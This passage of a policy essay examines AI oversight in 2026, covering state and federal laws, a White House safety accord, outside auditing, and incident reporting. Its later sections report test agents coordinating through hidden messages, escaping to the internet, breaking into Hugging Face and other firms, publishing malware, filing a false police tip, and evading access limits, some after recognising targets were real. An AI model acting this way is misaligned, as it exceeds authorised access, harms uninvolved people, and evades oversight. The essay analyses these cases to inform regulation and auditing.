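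These bills would restore much of the checking that SB 53 left out, but they would also make doubts about the state's capacity more serious. An office deciding whether to stop a training run that costs hundreds of millions of dollars needs people who can challenge the developer's own scientists, which takes more expertise than understanding a short incident report. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz supports both bills, but would not have endorsed one like SB 27 a year earlier, for fear that the state would carry it out badly or too aggressively (Mowshowitz, 2026, *RTFB*).

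### New York's RAISE Act

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, and it takes effect in January 2027. The legislature's original version would have forbidden the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Hochul negotiated amendments that removed this ban and brought the law close to SB 53. Both laws require published frameworks and use the same $500 million revenue threshold. New York's law is stricter in some ways. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days, and the maximum penalty rises to $3 million for repeat violations. The law also creates an office for frontier AI in the state's financial regulator. Illinois has since passed a similar law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

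### Whether federal law should override the states

Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law overrides conflicting state laws, a principle called preemption. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI rules, but the Senate rejected it by 99 votes to 1. That December President Trump signed an executive order calling for a single national framework. An executive order cannot repeal a state's law, so the administration still needed Congress or the courts to override state laws.

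The main proposal in Congress is the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a 269-page discussion draft by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported its release in June. For three years, the act would block state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. This would probably suspend most of SB 53. In return, large developers would have to address and disclose catastrophic risks and undergo audits twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Unions, consumer groups and House Democrats opposed the draft.

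The best argument for preemption is that a developer trains one model for the whole country. If California ordered a company to stop training, people in the other 49 states would lose the model without a vote. The federal government also has intelligence agencies and classified testing facilities that no state can match. The burden of satisfying many different state laws is a less convincing argument while New York and Illinois largely follow California.

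Opponents can answer that Congress would be replacing existing laws with an unproven federal system. States would also be unable to respond for three years. At METR's recent rate, the length of tasks that models can finish would double ten times in that period, growing about a thousandfold. Congress can learn from state laws what works. Newsom wants any federal law to set a minimum that states may exceed, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

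The case for federal control is strongest for orders to stop training or release, because these affect the whole country. It is weakest for disclosure, because a developer can send much the same documents to several states. Congress could therefore allow only a federal agency to issue stop orders and let states keep their reporting rules. But the federal testing centre would need far more money and legal authority to use this power well.

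Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) reported that nobody had formally introduced the draft by early December 2026. The next Congress meets on 3 January. California's legislature returns the same month, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on AI legislation.

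## The White House accord of September 2026 and outside auditors

The White House asked the largest developers for promises rather than wait for Congress to agree on a national law. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which the companies agreed to police themselves and hire outsiders to check the results. The signatories were Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, the chipmaker Nvidia, and xAI, which is part of SpaceX. Neither Amazon nor Microsoft signed, although Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, was among the guests at the White House that day, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026).

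### The four layers

The accord is two pages long. Its core is a set of four "layers of controls and audits", which Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* quotes at length:

1. The company monitors its models' abilities and behaviour during training and after release. It must cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and make sure that models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", as several had done that summer.
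2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes any faults.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator also assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company acts on them.

Banks have long used a similar structure, with risk managers, internal auditors, an outside accounting firm and a board committee. It can detect a fault that one department has missed or hidden, but it works only if people use it. Lehman Brothers, which collapsed in 2008, had an external auditor and a board committee on risk, but the committee met only twice a year in 2006 and 2007.

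The third layer is also narrow, because the auditor assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what they are intended to do. If a developer meant to review one in every thousand of its agents' actions, and did so, an auditor could truthfully report that the control worked. The accord doesn't require anyone outside the company to judge whether one in a thousand is enough.

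### Penalties, dates and an overseer

The accord sets no penalty for a company that breaks its commitments, and the White House announced no way to enforce it, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Trump called the accord "morally binding". It states that turning the measures into law may eventually make sense, but it creates no new legal duties, as Mascellino (2026) notes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

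Trump trusted the companies because each has a lot to lose. "They're really going to be policing each other," he told reporters, according to *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026). Developers have reason to fear a scandal, because customers can move to a rival, but the accord gives no company the right to inspect another, and a company can't police its rivals if it knows nothing about their internal tests. The six companies agreed only to meet regularly to set standards and share good practice.

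An overseer of sorts arrived in October. Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, with Vice President JD Vance and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, among its members, according to Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*. The force met the six companies on 3 December and agreed the first dates with them. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists these:

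| Date | Commitment |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form the internal team |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a timetable for technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of the board committee to review compliance |

The deadlines are in an odd order, because an auditor who starts on 31 December may have no standards to audit against for a month. The board committee could then meet to review compliance on the day those standards are due, before the auditor has had time to test anything. The companies promised only to "aim" for that meeting, according to the White House wording quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan points out that there is no deadline for finishing an audit. Under the accord,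 the auditor's findings go to the board, but the company doesn't have to publish them. By 6 December, none of the six companies appeared to have named its auditor.

### The Senate bill that failed the same day

While the executives were in Washington, Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, asked the Senate to make some of this compulsory. His Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act would create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department with power to set enforceable standards. Developers would have to give the board access to new frontier models at least 45 days before release, whereas the June executive order allows for 30 days and makes access voluntary. They would also need safety plans and would have to report incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if there was an imminent threat to national security.

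Warner asked for unanimous consent, a quick procedure that fails if a single senator objects, as Belmore (2026) explains in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, objected. He thought the bill gave the board and the department too much authority, and wanted a role for "independent judges". He also wanted any federal standard to address the growing number of state laws, and said Congress should not legislate hastily.

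The Senate never voted on the bill, so it is impossible to tell how much support it had. Cruz had a fair point about haste, because the bill did not yet have a number and unanimous consent would have passed it without the usual committee work. But the slower route was not going well either. Everett and Gold (2026) reported that morning, in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, that senators might not even introduce a joint bill before the November elections. Cruz said he was still working on one with the Republican leader, John Thune, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar.

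Brian Schatz of Hawaii, who co-sponsored Warner's bill, asked whether companies heading for the largest stock market listings in history would put safety before their share price. One Republican, Josh Hawley of Missouri, also called for mandatory tests that day in a newspaper article. Warner promised to keep trying after the elections, but if the bill doesn't pass before this Congress ends in January, it will lapse and he will have to start again.

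### What an audit examines

With no law in place, much of the accord's credibility depends on the auditors. An audit is broader than an evaluation, which tests a model, because it checks whether a company's claims about its models and safety practices are true. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage and colleagues, 2026) describes what this would involve. It comes from the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that promotes such audits and is led by Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI. The paper recommends that auditors examine misuse, unintended behaviour by models, the security of the company's secrets, and wider social effects such as dependence on chatbots.

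An auditor can learn things about a developer's safeguards that a test of the model alone would not show. Suppose a developer says that agents in its cyber tests cannot reach the internet. An auditor would first read the written rule and ask who can make exceptions, then inspect the network's settings and try to reach the internet from inside it. The auditor would next check the logs from a sample of past test runs for outside connections, and find out whether anybody noticed each one and what they did. Interviews with the engineers might reveal that people routinely switch the restriction off to save time.

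*Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that auditors who can only send prompts and read answers will miss problems they could find by examining the model's internals or the company's records.

| Access | What the auditor sees | What it can help establish |
|---|---|---|
| Public use | The product with its safeguards on | Whether known tricks defeat the safeguards |
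| Special access to the model | Unreleased versions, versions without safeguards, written reasoning | What the model can do when it doesn't refuse |
| Parameters | The model's internal workings | Whether training hid an ability instead of removing it |
| Documents, logs and staff | Training records, incident logs, interviews | Whether the company does what it says |

Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels" so that readers can tell a thorough audit from a superficial one. The levels range from a time-limited audit of particular systems, which is roughly the best that outsiders do now, to continuous checking that would hold up even if the company tried to deceive the auditor. The accord does not specify a level, so either a few weeks of testing a chatbot or a year of auditing inside the company could satisfy it.

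### Who does the work

Two kinds of organisation could take these jobs. Technical evaluators such as METR, Apollo Research and the security company Irregular are small but know how models behave. In October 2026, for example, METR published a review that found gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents. Accounting and certification firms have thousands of staff and know how to check records, but most have little experience of testing frontier models.

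Avani Desai, who runs the certification firm Schellman, argues in *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026) that a good audit needs both sets of skills. The professional body for American accountants has already joined with a company called AIUC to combine a standard security audit with quarterly technical tests of AI agents. Desai's central complaint is that the accord doesn't define who counts as an auditor, what independence means or what to do about conflicts of interest. That complaint isn't wrong just because Desai would profit from demand for audits.

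People can also read too much into a certificate. In January 2025 Anthropic announced that Schellman had certified it under ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI. The certificate confirms that a company has procedures for identifying and handling risks, but not that any particular model is safe.

### METR's assessment of GPT-5

METR's August 2025 report on OpenAI's GPT-5 is an example of a serious outside assessment. METR tested the model in the few weeks before its release. It considered three dangers: that the model could greatly speed up AI research, copy itself and survive without human help, or sabotage its developers' work. It did not assess the risks of biological weapons or ordinary cybercrime.

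Unlike an ordinary customer, METR could read the model's written reasoning. OpenAI also answered METR's questions about the model's training, including whether that training could have taught GPT-5 to keep its real reasoning out of the text. METR concluded that the model was unlikely to pose a catastrophic risk in any of the three ways. Its best estimate was that GPT-5 had a 50% chance of completing software tasks that take people about 2 hours 17 minutes, well short of what METR thought those dangers would require. The written reasoning also showed that the model sometimes realised it was in a test.

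The conclusion depended partly on OpenAI's answers, which METR could not independently verify. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to review and approve the report before METR could publish it. METR disclosed this condition and said that none of its other published reports had been subject to it. There is no evidence that OpenAI changed a finding, but readers can't know what METR would have written without the review, which makes the report less useful even if it is honest.

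The same year, Apollo Research tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and advised against releasing it because it was too ready to deceive. Anthropic published the advice in its own safety report and released a later version that it said had largely fixed the problem. Blunt outside findings can therefore reach the public, but Anthropic chose to publish these, and readers had to take its word that the fix had worked.

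### Money, secrecy and changing sides

Under the accord, each company will choose its auditor and presumably pay for the audit, which gives an auditor who wants to be hired again a reason to be lenient. In 2000, the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million for other services. Enron collapsed the following year, after Andersen had approved accounts that hid Enron's debts.

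The best evidence on how to pay auditors comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories used to choose and pay the private auditors who measured their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, ran a two-year experiment in which some factories were instead assigned a random auditor, who received a fixed fee from a central pool and knew that someone might repeat the measurements. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the legal limit, and the factories cut their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the effect came from payment alone. Smoke measurements are also easier to repeat than tests of a model, which may recognise that it is being tested. Still, the results are a strong reason to pay auditors from a common pool, as Guha and colleagues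 describe, rather than through six private contracts.

METR avoids part of the problem by not charging developers for its evaluations, although it accepts free access and computing credits from them. It relies on donations, which suit a handful of studies a year better than permanent audits of six large companies. Alternatively, federally funded research centres, which Liu would use to check the NSA's decisions, could audit developers without taking their fees.

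An evaluator that refuses the fee still depends on the developer for access. A developer that dislikes a report can choose not to invite the evaluator back, and confidentiality terms can stop the evaluator from telling anyone why. Some secrecy is necessary, since an auditor with full access will see trade secrets and unfixed security flaws. A better contract would let the company remove only those details, and would let the auditor say publicly that it disagreed with a deletion. Desai points out that an auditor who agrees to look at only a few controls may write an accurate report that customers mistake for an endorsement of the whole system.

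The third threat is that people move back and forth between developers and auditors. The field is small, and many evaluators used to work for the developers. Beth Barnes, who founded METR, came from OpenAI, as did Brundage. This is partly unavoidable, because few other employers could have taught them how frontier models work. The risk is greater when an auditor hopes for a job at the company under review, which would probably pay much more. The accord has no rule comparable to the American law that bars an accounting firm from auditing a company whose chief executive or finance chief worked on its audit for that firm within the past year.

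### Whether safety researchers should leave

On 8 October 2026, nine days after the signing, Bengio published an essay titled *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. His call is directly relevant to the accord, because its first two layers consist of company employees and its third needs people with the same training.

Safety researchers have good reasons to leave AI companies. Governments and auditors can hire experienced people only if some are willing to earn less. A researcher outside the company can criticise it more freely, within the limits of old confidentiality agreements. Respected safety staff may also make a company look more careful than it is, which helps it recruit, raise money and resist regulation.

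The case for staying is that employees see the models first. They can run tests that outsiders don't have the access to run, and argue against a release before it happens. If the most cautious people resign, the company will still train its next model, with less cautious people checking it. The advice of those who leave would also lose value, because at the recent pace of progress their knowledge would be out of date within months.

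An employee whose warnings management ignores may do more good at an auditor or a regulator, but one who can delay a release is hard to replace. A mass departure this winter would be badly timed because it would weaken the companies' internal checks before any outside auditor had finished its work.

### The model OpenAI did not release

The best recent evidence for internal control came on 28 September 2026, the day before the accord, when Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, who leads safety at OpenAI, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which examine whether a model does what its developer and users intend. The Wall Street Journal, which first reported the story, described problems with deception and with keeping to authorised tasks.

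No government ordered this costly decision, and it is hard to see who else could have made it. The British and American testing centres can't block a release, and the European Commission's powers apply mainly to models on the market. OpenAI's staff had the model, the tests and the authority to act. In November the company wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* that its stricter requirements were slowing its releases.

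Outsiders had to take nearly all of this on trust. They could not see the tests, the pass mark or how far short the model fell, and they didn't know whether OpenAI's employees kept using it. California's law requires a transparency report only when a developer releases a model, so a developer that shelves one doesn't have to publish anything about it, though the state should receive a confidential summary of the risks from internal use. In November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. UK AISI tested that model's hacking skills, which gives little evidence of whether it is more honest than the one OpenAI held back. Astra may have passed the tests its predecessor failed, or OpenAI may have changed them.

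The public also gets a selective picture, because it hears when a company announces that it is withholding a model over bad results, but not when a company releases a model despite equally bad results. Duball cites a New York Times report that OpenAI had ignored its staff's concerns about cybersecurity months before its agents broke into Hugging Face. According to company emails, executives had pressed for faster testing, which went ahead without adequate security checks. Both accounts may be right, in which case the company's internal controls worked in one case and failed in another, and an outsider could not have predicted which.

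An auditor could be most useful here by confirming that OpenAI ran the tests it described, and that it gave GPT-6.1 Astra's successor the same tests with the same pass mark. The auditor could do this without publishing the tests or deciding whether Astra was safe.

### What academic researchers need

Auditors look at what a contract covers, while university researchers can ask questions that no company would pay for, such as whether the standard tests measure anything useful, and anyone can check their published methods. To do this with frontier models, researchers need, among other things, legal protection, such as the safe harbour that California left out of its law, and a model that stays the same. Developers often update or withdraw a model within a year or so, after which nobody can repeat an experiment on it.

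They also need to run the model enough times to get a reliable result. OpenAI's programme for researchers has offered grants of up to $1,000 in credits. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run through Zero Energy cost about $50, so $1,000 would pay for about 20 runs at that price. If a safeguard held in all 20, the researcher could conclude only, with 95 per cent confidence, that it fails less than about 14 per cent of the time.

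Public programmes help mainly with computing power. In January 2024, the US National Science Foundation started a pilot of the National AI Research Resource, which gives academics time on government and company machines. Its partners include Anthropic, Google, Nvidia and OpenAI, so researchers still depend on the industry. In 2025, Britain opened Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol with 5,448 advanced Nvidia chips.

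Isambard-AI is large by academic standards. If its chips ran at 40 per cent of their top speed, a typical rate for training, the whole machine would need about 53 days to perform the 10^25 operations at which the EU presumes systemic risk, and almost a year and a half to reach California's threshold of 10^26. No university group will get the entire machine for that long, so academics can't train their own frontier model to study how dangerous behaviour develops.

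Studying a finished model takes far less computing power than training one, provided its parameters are available. The National Deep Inference Fabric, a project based at Northeastern University with $9 million from the National Science Foundation, runs large open-weight models on shared machines and lets researchers anywhere examine and alter the models' internal workings. It can't offer this for Claude, Gemini or GPT-6, because their parameters are secret, and more public computing power would not change that. A government that wanted academics to study the leading models would also have to negotiate access, for example by asking developers to host approved experiments on their own machines and return only the results.

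## The agent incidents of 2026 and the duty to report them

During 2026, agents that OpenAI, Anthropic and UK AISI were testing broke into the systems of organisations uninvolved in the tests, or sent them false information. Several of those organisations noticed nothing until a developer told them, in some cases months later. In October the White House said that AI companies must disclose such incidents and repair the damage, but it cited no law requiring this.

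### How OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face

The break-in at Hugging Face began with a test called ExploitGym, in which a model must break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden text called a flag. OpenAI ran the test with reduced safeguards to measure what its models could do, but meant to keep them off the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most of the activity came from an internal research model that the company never intended to release.

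Agents stuck on their tasks found a way to leave messages for one another on a shared internal system, then used that system to reach the internet. On 10 July, one agent found login details that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed. Over the next few days, the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained some private data.

The agents were looking for answers to the test. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed in their messages came from those 198. Most of the agents already had the right flag, but some had read online that the test also checked how a model found it, so they kept going. OpenAI's version had no such check, and the break-in did not raise their scores.

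Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first, with the help of AI that sorts its security alerts. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, the company blamed an autonomous agent but didn't know whose it was. It had already reported the attack to law enforcement. OpenAI's own monitoring raised an alert on 19 July. OpenAI staff connected the alert to the intrusion the next day, and on 21 July OpenAI announced that its models were responsible. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, the case was likely to raise questions about liability and disclosure standards.

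OpenAI took 55 days from the first unintended internet connection, on 26 May, to link its agents to the break-in, and it could have done so much sooner. One of its teams had seen an agent using the message system and reaching the internet in late May, but the people who handled a related outage in early July did not know how significant this was. They rebuilt the system, which happened to erase the messages, and the tests resumed. By 8 July the agents were exchanging messages again. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed several warning signs.

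In updates to its first public account, OpenAI (2026) reported that the agents had affected outside companies besides Hugging Face, using exposed login details for four accounts on four other services. It promised to notify the owners of affected services directly. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, wanted OpenAI to release the details for the industry to study, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* (2026). OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August, the same day that METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI, published their own investigation.

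### What Anthropic found when it looked

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company began the review on 23 July, stopped all such tests that day, and had found three incidents by the next day. On 27 July it notified two of the affected organisations, neither of which had noticed the incidents, and tried to notify the third, which it had not yet been able to reach. The earliest activity dated from April, so it had gone undetected for about three months.

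In all three cases Anthropic had asked Claude to find a flag in a simulated network and told it that it had no internet access. But the connection was open because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the security company that supplied the tests.

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, and got into a database containing several hundred rows of data. Its written reasoning recognised that the company was real, but it carried on.
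- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public library, where 15 real systems downloaded and ran it within about an hour. One belonged to a security company, and Claude used login details from it to get further into that company's systems. Early on, Claude wrote that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but then concluded that it was in a simulation.
- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

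Anthropic considers these incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because Claude had false information about where it was. That is a fair account of the third case and part of the second, but it explains much less about Opus 4.7, which kept attacking after it had worked out where it really was.

Anthropic's first search missed a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The company found it in August among test runs it had overlooked, while assembling records for METR. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million of them for Claude to review, and the company found nothing else as serious, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

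UK AISI had a similar problem with Mythos 5, which it had asked to find a flag in a simulated network. This time the testers had deliberately left internet access on, as was then their usual practice. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the test that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). By comparison, Anthropic's first three incidents involved only 6 of 141,006 runs, probably because most of the others had no internet access. UK AISI published a report on 4 August.

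Outsiders had little means of getting more information. Even a member of Congress, acting alone, cannot compel a company to answer questions. Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, wrote to Anthropic on 10 August and received an answer two weeks later. In a second letter, the Office of Rep. Casar (2026) called that answer "insufficient" because Anthropic had not released its logs or addressed how often the models it used internally had acted outside their authorised limits in the past year.

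### The disclosure of 9 October

Anthropic kept searching and began to include less serious cases. On 9 October it published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which describes four kinds of behaviour. Claude had used a basic software flaw to run commands on someone else's server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, got around restrictions on data that required a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on its web tool. *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the server belonged to a university and one of the databases to a state agency.

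Anthropic didn't name most of the organisations, partly at their request, but some soon became known. The day before, it had told the State Department that a model had submitted 20 applications for non-immigrant visas through the department's public form, one in May and 19 in August. According to a State Department official cited in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026), the department had processed none of them and nobody had hacked its systems.

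The false police tip came from Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had assigned the model to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). On 18 July, one of those pages was PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the Philadelphia police collect tips about open cases. Claude filled in the form as if it might have information about a murder. The website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to detectives.

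The company attributes most of the behaviour it found to "persistence", meaning that when Claude can't complete a task, it works around the obstacle instead of stopping. This explains the fees and access tokens well, but it seems a poor explanation of the police tip, where Claude faced no obstacle. The likelier cause of the tip was the assignment itself, which required a model to perform tasks on real websites that nobody had checked.

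Anthropic judged the impact minimal. That is probably right for the cases it described, but the impact was minimal partly by luck. If the spam filter had let the tip through, detectives might have spent time on it and a grieving family might have been given false hope. Rijo also points out that Anthropic investigated itself and did not publish how many incidents it found, how many transcripts it reviewed or how often the behaviour occurred. Readers can therefore judge only how severe the described cases were.

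The police learned about the tip when Anthropic contacted them on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). Landymore (2026) reported in *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* that they were angry about the delay. In a statement quoted by Fortune, the police said technology companies must prevent their systems from "submitting false information to law enforcement".

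Anthropic briefed the White House and notified the agencies involved. It is changing Claude's training, and it suspended live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that new monitoring tools reliably catch such behaviour. The tools blocked every case in the report, but Anthropic already knew about those cases, so this is weak evidence that they would catch a new kind. Suspending access also makes the tests less realistic, so Anthropic may learn less about how an agent will behave once customers let it use the web.

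### The White House demand

President Trump's new task force, the Super Intelligence Force, responded the same day. Its leaders said in a statement to Axios that companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and repair the harm, and that the process "is not optional". Until then the federal approach had been voluntary. The leaders also wanted Anthropic to be fully open with the affected organisations and the public, and to help anyone it had harmed.

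The task force cited no statute. It based the duty on the government's responsibility for national security and on a "memorandum of understanding" with the leading developers, which presumably means the September accord. But the accord creates no legal duties, and its promises cover only the companies that signed it. The statement's phrase "unauthorized and fraudulent use" recalls the federal law against computer crime, which punishes intrusions but doesn't require anyone to report them.

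It was just as vague about the details. Its only deadline was "immediately", and it didn't say whether that ran from the event or its discovery. It didn't define an incident, so a company that wanted to comply would have to guess whether one spam form counted. It also didn't say which office should receive reports from companies in general, and Curi and colleagues noted that it left enforcement and penalties unclear.

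The government can still put pressure on a company. Andrew Ferguson, a co-chair of the task force, also chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which can sue businesses that deceive the public. The FTC might use that power against a developer that promised to disclose incidents and then hid one. Companies also remember the export controls of June, which took two Anthropic models offline. But a developer can't predict how the government would respond to a late report.

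Little had followed by early December. In November, the White House said Trump had formally established the task force and ordered his science advisers to study AI risks, according to an Associated Press report carried by ABC News. The administration still had not explained how it would monitor companies' compliance with the accord. On 3 December, the task force and the six signatories agreed on dates, but none of them concerns incident reports. Reporting therefore remains a demand by officials, and making it a general legal requirement would probably take a law such as Senator Warner's failed bill.

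### The police tip under two laws

California and the EU already have reporting deadlines, so the Philadelphia tip can be used to test them. California normally allows 15 days, and the EU's Code of Practice allows 2 to 15, depending on the harm. Both periods begin when the developer learns of the incident.

The task force said Anthropic had discovered the incidents in late September, without giving a date. The table assumes 25 September.

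| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the tip |
|---|---|---|
| 18 July | Claude submits the tip | 0 |
| 2 August | A 15-day limit would end, if it ran from the event | 15 |
| 25 September (assumed) | Anthropic discovers the tip | 69 |
| 7 October | Anthropic tells the police | 81 |
| 9 October | Anthropic publishes its report | 83 |
| 10 October | A 15-day limit ends, if it runs from discovery | 84 |

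On this assumption, Anthropic told both the police and the public in time, although nearly 12 weeks had passed. If it had made the discovery on 21 September, the deadline would have been 6 October, and it would have told the police a day late. Either way, most of the delay arose because nobody at Anthropic had noticed the tip, and neither deadline addresses that kind of delay.

Neither law appears to require a report of this incident. The tip caused no death, injury or catastrophe, so in California it could qualify only under the category for models that deceive their developers and raise the risk of a catastrophe. Claude gave misleading information to a police website, not to Anthropic, and the tip didn't make a catastrophe more likely. It is also unclear whether Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, was trained with enough computation for the law to cover it.

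The AI Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights. A tip that an American website discarded as spam led to none of these. A similar tip that led police in Berlin to detain an innocent person might qualify, since the detention could breach fundamental rights. Anthropic would then have up to 15 days to report it, if the Act classed the model as posing systemic risk.

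Even if the tip had been reportable, the rules would have required Anthropic to inform only California's emergency office or the European AI Office, which may or may not contact the victim. The Philadelphia police complained about not hearing from Anthropic, but neither set of rules would have given them a right to be told.

The Hugging Face break-in was far more serious, but California also concluded that it fell below the reporting threshold. The European Code sets a five-day limit for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches. OpenAI connected its agents to the break-in on 20 July, so if the Code applied, a first report was due by 25 July. OpenAI's public announcement came well within that period. It is harder to say whether OpenAI had to report at all, because the main model was never on the market, although GPT-5.6 Sol was also involved.

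### How aviation and cybersecurity spread the lessons

In December 1974 an airliner hit a mountain while approaching Dulles airport near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same mountain on the same approach. United warned its own pilots but had no reliable way to warn pilots at other airlines.

The Aviation Safety Reporting System began in 1976 in response to this failure. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others can report a near miss or their own mistake. The reports go to NASA, which can't punish anyone, because pilots had been reluctant to confess to the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). NASA removes the names and puts reports in a public database. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension. The protection doesn't cover crimes or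 accidents, and airlines must still report accidents to the investigators.

In 2022 the US Congress passed a law directing CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, to write a rule requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cyber incidents within 72 hours. The law makes reporting an incident safer than hiding it, because regulators may not punish a company solely on the basis of what its report reveals, and CISA can subpoena a company it suspects of not reporting.

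AI companies have already learned from one another's disclosures. Anthropic began its review two days after OpenAI's announcement and found break-ins that it might otherwise have missed for much longer. Hugging Face advised other companies to have an open-weight model ready before they need to analyse an attack. When it tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, their safeguards blocked its requests because they couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker, so it used the open-weight model GLM-5.2 instead.

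This exchange depended on companies choosing to publish. The OECD runs a public monitor of AI incidents, which classifies an event as an incident if it has caused harm and as a hazard if it plausibly could. The monitor didn't count the government's suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as an incident because nobody had reported actual harm (OECD, *US Government Restricts Access to Anthropic's Advanced AI Models Over Security Concerns*, 2026). But the monitor works from news stories, so it can't include a near miss that a company keeps to itself.

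An AI version of the aviation system would need a recipient with technical expertise and no power to punish. The US testing centre, CAISSI, fits that description, but it has stopped publishing its research, and developers couldn't learn from incident reports if it kept those private too. Removing names would also protect AI companies less than it protects pilots. There are hundreds of thousands of pilots but only a handful of frontier developers, so a few details about a test might identify the company.

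### Whether compulsory reports deter candour

Anthropic found its incidents because it searched for them. When it published the results, it received a critical letter from Congress, a public rebuke from the White House and a complaint from the police. A rival that never checked its logs would have avoided all three. If reports also led to fines, the argument goes, companies would search less, describe what they found as vaguely as possible and have lawyers edit every sentence. The deadlines in California and the EU could further discourage searching, because companies only have to report incidents they discover.

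This is a serious objection to punishing companies for what they report, but a weaker one to requiring reports. Voluntary disclosure leaves gaps. Anthropic left out the number of incidents in October, and OpenAI announced its part in the break-in only after the victim had gone public and called the police. There is no reason to think OpenAI would otherwise have stayed silent, but outsiders could not have known if it had. A purely voluntary system also disadvantages the most open companies, since their rivals can keep similar problems secret.

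A reporting law could avoid much of the problem by penalising concealment and failure to look for incidents, while partly protecting companies that report promptly. It could require developers to review the records of any agent with internet access within, say, 30 days. Anthropic would then have had to review the Philadelphia run by 17 August, about seven weeks before it told the police. Auditors could sample the records to check that the reviews were happening. A company would have less to gain from not looking if an auditor might find the incident anyway.

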